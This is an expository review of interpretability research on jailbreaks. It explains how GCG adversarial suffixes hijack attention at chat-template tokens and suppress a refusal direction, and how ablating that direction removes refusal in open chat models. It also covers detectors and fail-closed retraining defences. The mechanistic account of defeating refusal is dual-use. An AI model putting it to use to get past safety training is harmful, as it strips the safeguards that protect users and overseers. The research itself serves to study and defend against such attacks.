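r = (mean of h(x) over harmful requests) − (mean of h(x) over harmless requests)

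Here h(x) stands for the activations on request x, measured at the last tokens of the chat template, the text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations must come from the request. The subtraction gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

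"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes experiments on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed a single direction linked to refusal from the models' activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, declined, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

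These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but not what it represents. The harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the comparison can't separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. The yoga answer fits both readings. The model may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or may have started to refuse and then supplied a typical reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning, and use "refusal direction" only to describe its effect.

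### One suffix in a small model

The same paper examined a single adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the 13 models. The researchers took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the activations at the last token before the reply matched the refusal direction.

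The match was strong for the requests alone and stayed strong with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The random suffixes serve as a control, showing that extra text alone doesn't weaken the match.

Arditi and colleagues also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at that token. These heads normally attended to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended mainly to it and contributed less to the refusal direction.

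The experiment shows that the refusal signal disappears when this suffix works, but not that its disappearance causes the model to comply. A direct test would restore the refusal direction while the suffix was present and check whether the model refused again. The direction probably does play a causal role, since adding it makes models refuse harmless requests. The larger problem is that the experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, and that case might be unusual.

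### Where a suffix acts

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimizing each for one harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

A suffix can affect the reply only if later tokens attend to it. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when the final template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking attention from other groups, such as the first words of the reply, only occasionally stopped an attack.

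The suffix must do more than make the model open with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and repeated the test. For most suffixes, the block still made more than 60% of the attacks fail, so its effect can't come only from preventing that opening.

The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same harmful request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that didn't. Copying the attention output at the template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply, from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The effect of a suffix therefore passes mainly through these tokens, where Arditi and colleagues had measured the loss of the refusal signal.

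### How a suffix can crowd out a request

To compare the influence of the suffix and the request, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up what attention adds to the activations at the last template token. Let Y be the total that one layer's attention adds there, and Y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The group's share is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

and the shares of all groups add up to 1. They averaged these shares over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests. The share of GCG suffixes was over 1.5 times that of other added text, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and hand-written demands that the model comply. The request's share shrank accordingly. In one example, its influence began to fade at around the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth.

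A suffix can have this effect without expressing any concept related to refusal, because each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. Suppose a head gives the request a weight of 9 and everything else a combined weight of 1, so that 90% of its attention goes to the request. If a suffix adds a further weight of 20, the request gets 9 out of 30, or 30%. The signal that the head carries from the request to the template tokens is then a third as strong. The suffix only has to draw attention in the right heads, but most random strings don't.

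A suffix could succeed just by keeping the model from using the meaning of the request. If suffixes work this way, it would be a mistake to look for a hidden message in them, even though some garbled prompts do contain meaning that models can recover.

However, the share measures only the size of a contribution, not its content. Suppose the request contributes (2, 3), the suffix (7, −3) and the remaining tokens (1, 0), for a total of (10, 0). The suffix has a share of 70% and the request 20%. If the second number is the refusal signal, the suffix has cancelled the request's signal rather than crowded it out. The shares would be the same if the request contributed (2, 0) and the suffix (7, 0), with no refusal signal to cancel.

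In the attention heads that Arditi and colleagues examined, attention shifted away from the request as the heads' refusal signal fell. This supports the explanation that the suffix crowds out the request, but the evidence comes from one suffix. Copying the attention output doesn't settle the matter, because it transfers both the loss of the request's influence and anything the suffix adds. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that they could measure a suffix's dominance along a single direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. Different suffixes may therefore add something in common, but they leave open what that is.

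### Which suffixes work on other requests

If suffixes work by drawing attention away from the request, those with greater influence should work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55, across 350 suffixes, between a suffix's share in layer 20 and the number of requests it worked on. This leaves much of the variation unexplained, but the relation also held when they measured the shares only in attacks the model refused, so a large share is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

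Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, instead measured how suffixes move activations relative to the refusal direction. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests in each of four models, and tested every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimized for. For each pair of request and suffix, they calculated:

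- how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction;
- the "push", which is how far the suffix lowers that activation;
- the sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

A regression used all three measures to predict whether the attack would succeed. The table converts its coefficients into the factor by which the odds of success change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

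| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Request's own refusal signal | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | not significant |
| Sideways shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

The push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own signal mattered more. Sideways shifts had smaller effects that differed in sign between models.

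Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the reply, in the same prompts whose outcomes they were predicting, which partly explains these numbers. A model that is about to comply will probably have a weak refusal signal, whatever its reason for complying, so we should expect a strong association. The result shows that successful attacks usually involve a drop along this direction, but not how the suffix causes that drop.

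The similarity between requests is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to the suffix. A suffix was only slightly more likely to work on requests similar to the one it was optimized for, and similarity explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Suffixes therefore seem to carry little information about the topic of the original request, as one would expect if they work by drawing attention away from the text before them.

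The same measures predicted which suffixes made for Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen. So few suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 that none of the measures was significant in that direction. There is therefore much less evidence on transfer between models than on transfer between requests.

### Signs of harm that remain in the request

In a chat model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request's tokens.

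In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those earlier activations matter for refusal. They ran Qwen 2.5 3B on pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They then copied one token's activations in three consecutive layers from the harmful run into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused the harmless request.

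Copying the activations at the word "bomb" made the model refuse, which is unsurprising because doing so inserts the harmful word's meaning. Copying them at the next token had almost no effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers, apparently because the model had used the harmful word to build a new signal at that token. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. A set of 40 pairs showed the same general pattern.

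Hu and colleagues then trained a detector on these activations, using ordinary prompts and no known attacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of a set of difficult harmless requests, the detector caught 85% to 97% of GCG attacks on three models. A simpler linear classifier caught 64% to 83%. Even when a suffix removes the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, enough information usually remains elsewhere to recognize the harmful request.

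It is less clear that the detector is picking up an early stage of refusal. The activations at those tokens also represent the harmful content, so a detector of harmful content would give similar results. The copying experiment shows that these activations are sufficient to start a refusal, but as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't identify which components the model needs to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) separate harm from refusal more directly. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found a harmfulness direction at the request's tokens and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. A model can still represent a request as harmful while an attack suppresses its refusal. This could explain a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention between their result and earlier research. Their suffix strongly reduced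 the refusal direction, but the earlier research had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They used "refusal features" for those common to all seven categories and "harm features" for those specific to some. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activation of the refusal features by about half, while suppressing random features lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features. The labels are approximate, though, because a feature for harm in general would count as a refusal feature.

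Yeo and colleagues found that GCG did not work well on these models, so they used readable suffixes that reframe the request. These lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Meaningful text can therefore weaken the refusal signal, as gibberish can, so a weaker signal is not evidence that a suffix is meaningless.

### One refusal direction or several

The 2024 result showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but it did not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that control refusal when added or removed. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Any positively weighted mixture of a cone's basic directions also affects refusal, although the effect became less reliable as they added dimensions.

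The directions in a cone could all work by overlapping with one important direction, so a cone doesn't prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Even directions at right angles can be connected, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, the activation of another fell in later layers. They then searched for directions that left each other's activation unchanged throughout the network, and again found several that affected refusal. But all the searches used the same target responses, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

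Directions also differ with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, applied the method of subtracting averages to 11 categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that a model cannot carry out. The resulting directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53° to 66°). But whichever direction was added, the effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests was nearly the same. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

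The difference was larger when the researchers removed the safety direction. The models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that the activations behind mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful ones.

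Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They added dimensions until doing so no longer made it easier to cause or prevent refusals. One dimension was enough for harmful requests in both Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, although several different directions worked about equally well. When the model had been instructed to decline everything, five dimensions were not enough.

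The two cases are not fully comparable. For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues derived the directions from activations before the reply, while for general refusals they used activations at the end of a complete reply. In Qwen, removing three or more dimensions also began to make the text incoherent, which lowered the scores. Still, the results agree with Joad and colleagues' finding that the direction found in 2024 controls refusals of harmful requests but not every kind of refusal.

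### A weak point in a larger mechanism

If refusal involves several features, it is surprising that suppressing one direction is so effective. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain that several features may contribute to refusal without serving as backups for one another. If the others can't maintain refusal when one fails, the system still has a single point of failure.

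In one comparison, six kinds of attack, including GCG suffixes, role-play and persuasive rewording, all lowered the activation of the same refusal direction, by up to 83%. The attacks have so little text in common that they are unlikely to share a hidden concept, but they may exploit the same weakness in the model.

To test the explanation, Coalson and Hong retrained models so that refusal no longer depended on one direction. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Across five models, the average success rate of the six attacks fell from 28% to 1.6%. They reran the GCG search against each retrained model, so the drop did not come from reusing suffixes made for the original models.

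A comparison in Llama 3 8B shows why the independence of directions matters more than their number. Blocking only the latest direction in each round also produced several directions that could cause refusals, but removing all ten from that model led it to give harmful answers to 97% of harmful requests. The model trained with all earlier directions blocked did so for 1%. GCG suffixes lowered each of its five active directions by 10% to 15%.

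The results support the view that ordinary suffixes exploit a weak point, although backups may not be the only way to remove it. Another training method, which makes models resist harmful changes to their activations, reduced the average success rate to 2.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from 1.6%. The retrained Llama model also still refused without any of its ten directions, which suggests that part of its refusal mechanism isn't a single direction.

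In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested 30 hand-written attacks on Llama 2 7B, four of which succeeded. Success correlated with changes in the paths that information took through the network (0.46), but not with the number of suppressed features. This is weak evidence against this account, because they compared each attack with a harmless request, such as one about cooking, and not with the same harmful request without the attack. A harmless request would hardly activate safety features, so there was little for an attack to suppress. The study also had few successes and did not test optimized suffixes, the kind of attack discussed here.

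All this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. Even the 2026 studies mostly used models released in 2024 or earlier, with at most 14 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and the later studies do not test this.

### What a search for an agreeable opening finds

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request, which is expected to lead to a harmful answer. The search therefore favors any suffix that makes this opening more likely, whether or not it changes how the model classifies the request.

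Ben-Tov and colleagues found attacks that met this objective but still failed, because the model began with "Sure" and then refused. These suffixes resemble the prompts that produced a planted text without matching its trigger, which also met the search's target without doing what the researchers intended. Other suffixes made harmful answers more likely even when the researchers had already supplied an agreeable opening, an effect that the search did not measure.

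The objective may also help explain why the template tokens are so important. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so a search that rewards the first words will favour suffixes that act there. Supplying the opening doesn't remove this bias, because the suffixes were still found by searching for ones that produce an opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, which would make the template tokens a real weakness in the model too. Their experiments can't show how much of the pattern comes from the model's training and how much from the search.

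Wollschläger and colleagues extended the usual search objective to reward suffixes that also lowered a second refusal direction, which operates independently of the direction from 2024. The resulting suffixes strongly reduced the second direction, showing that a model's input can affect it, not just direct edits to activations. However, they compared these suffixes with requests that had no suffix, so it remains unknown whether suffixes from the usual search also lower the second direction.
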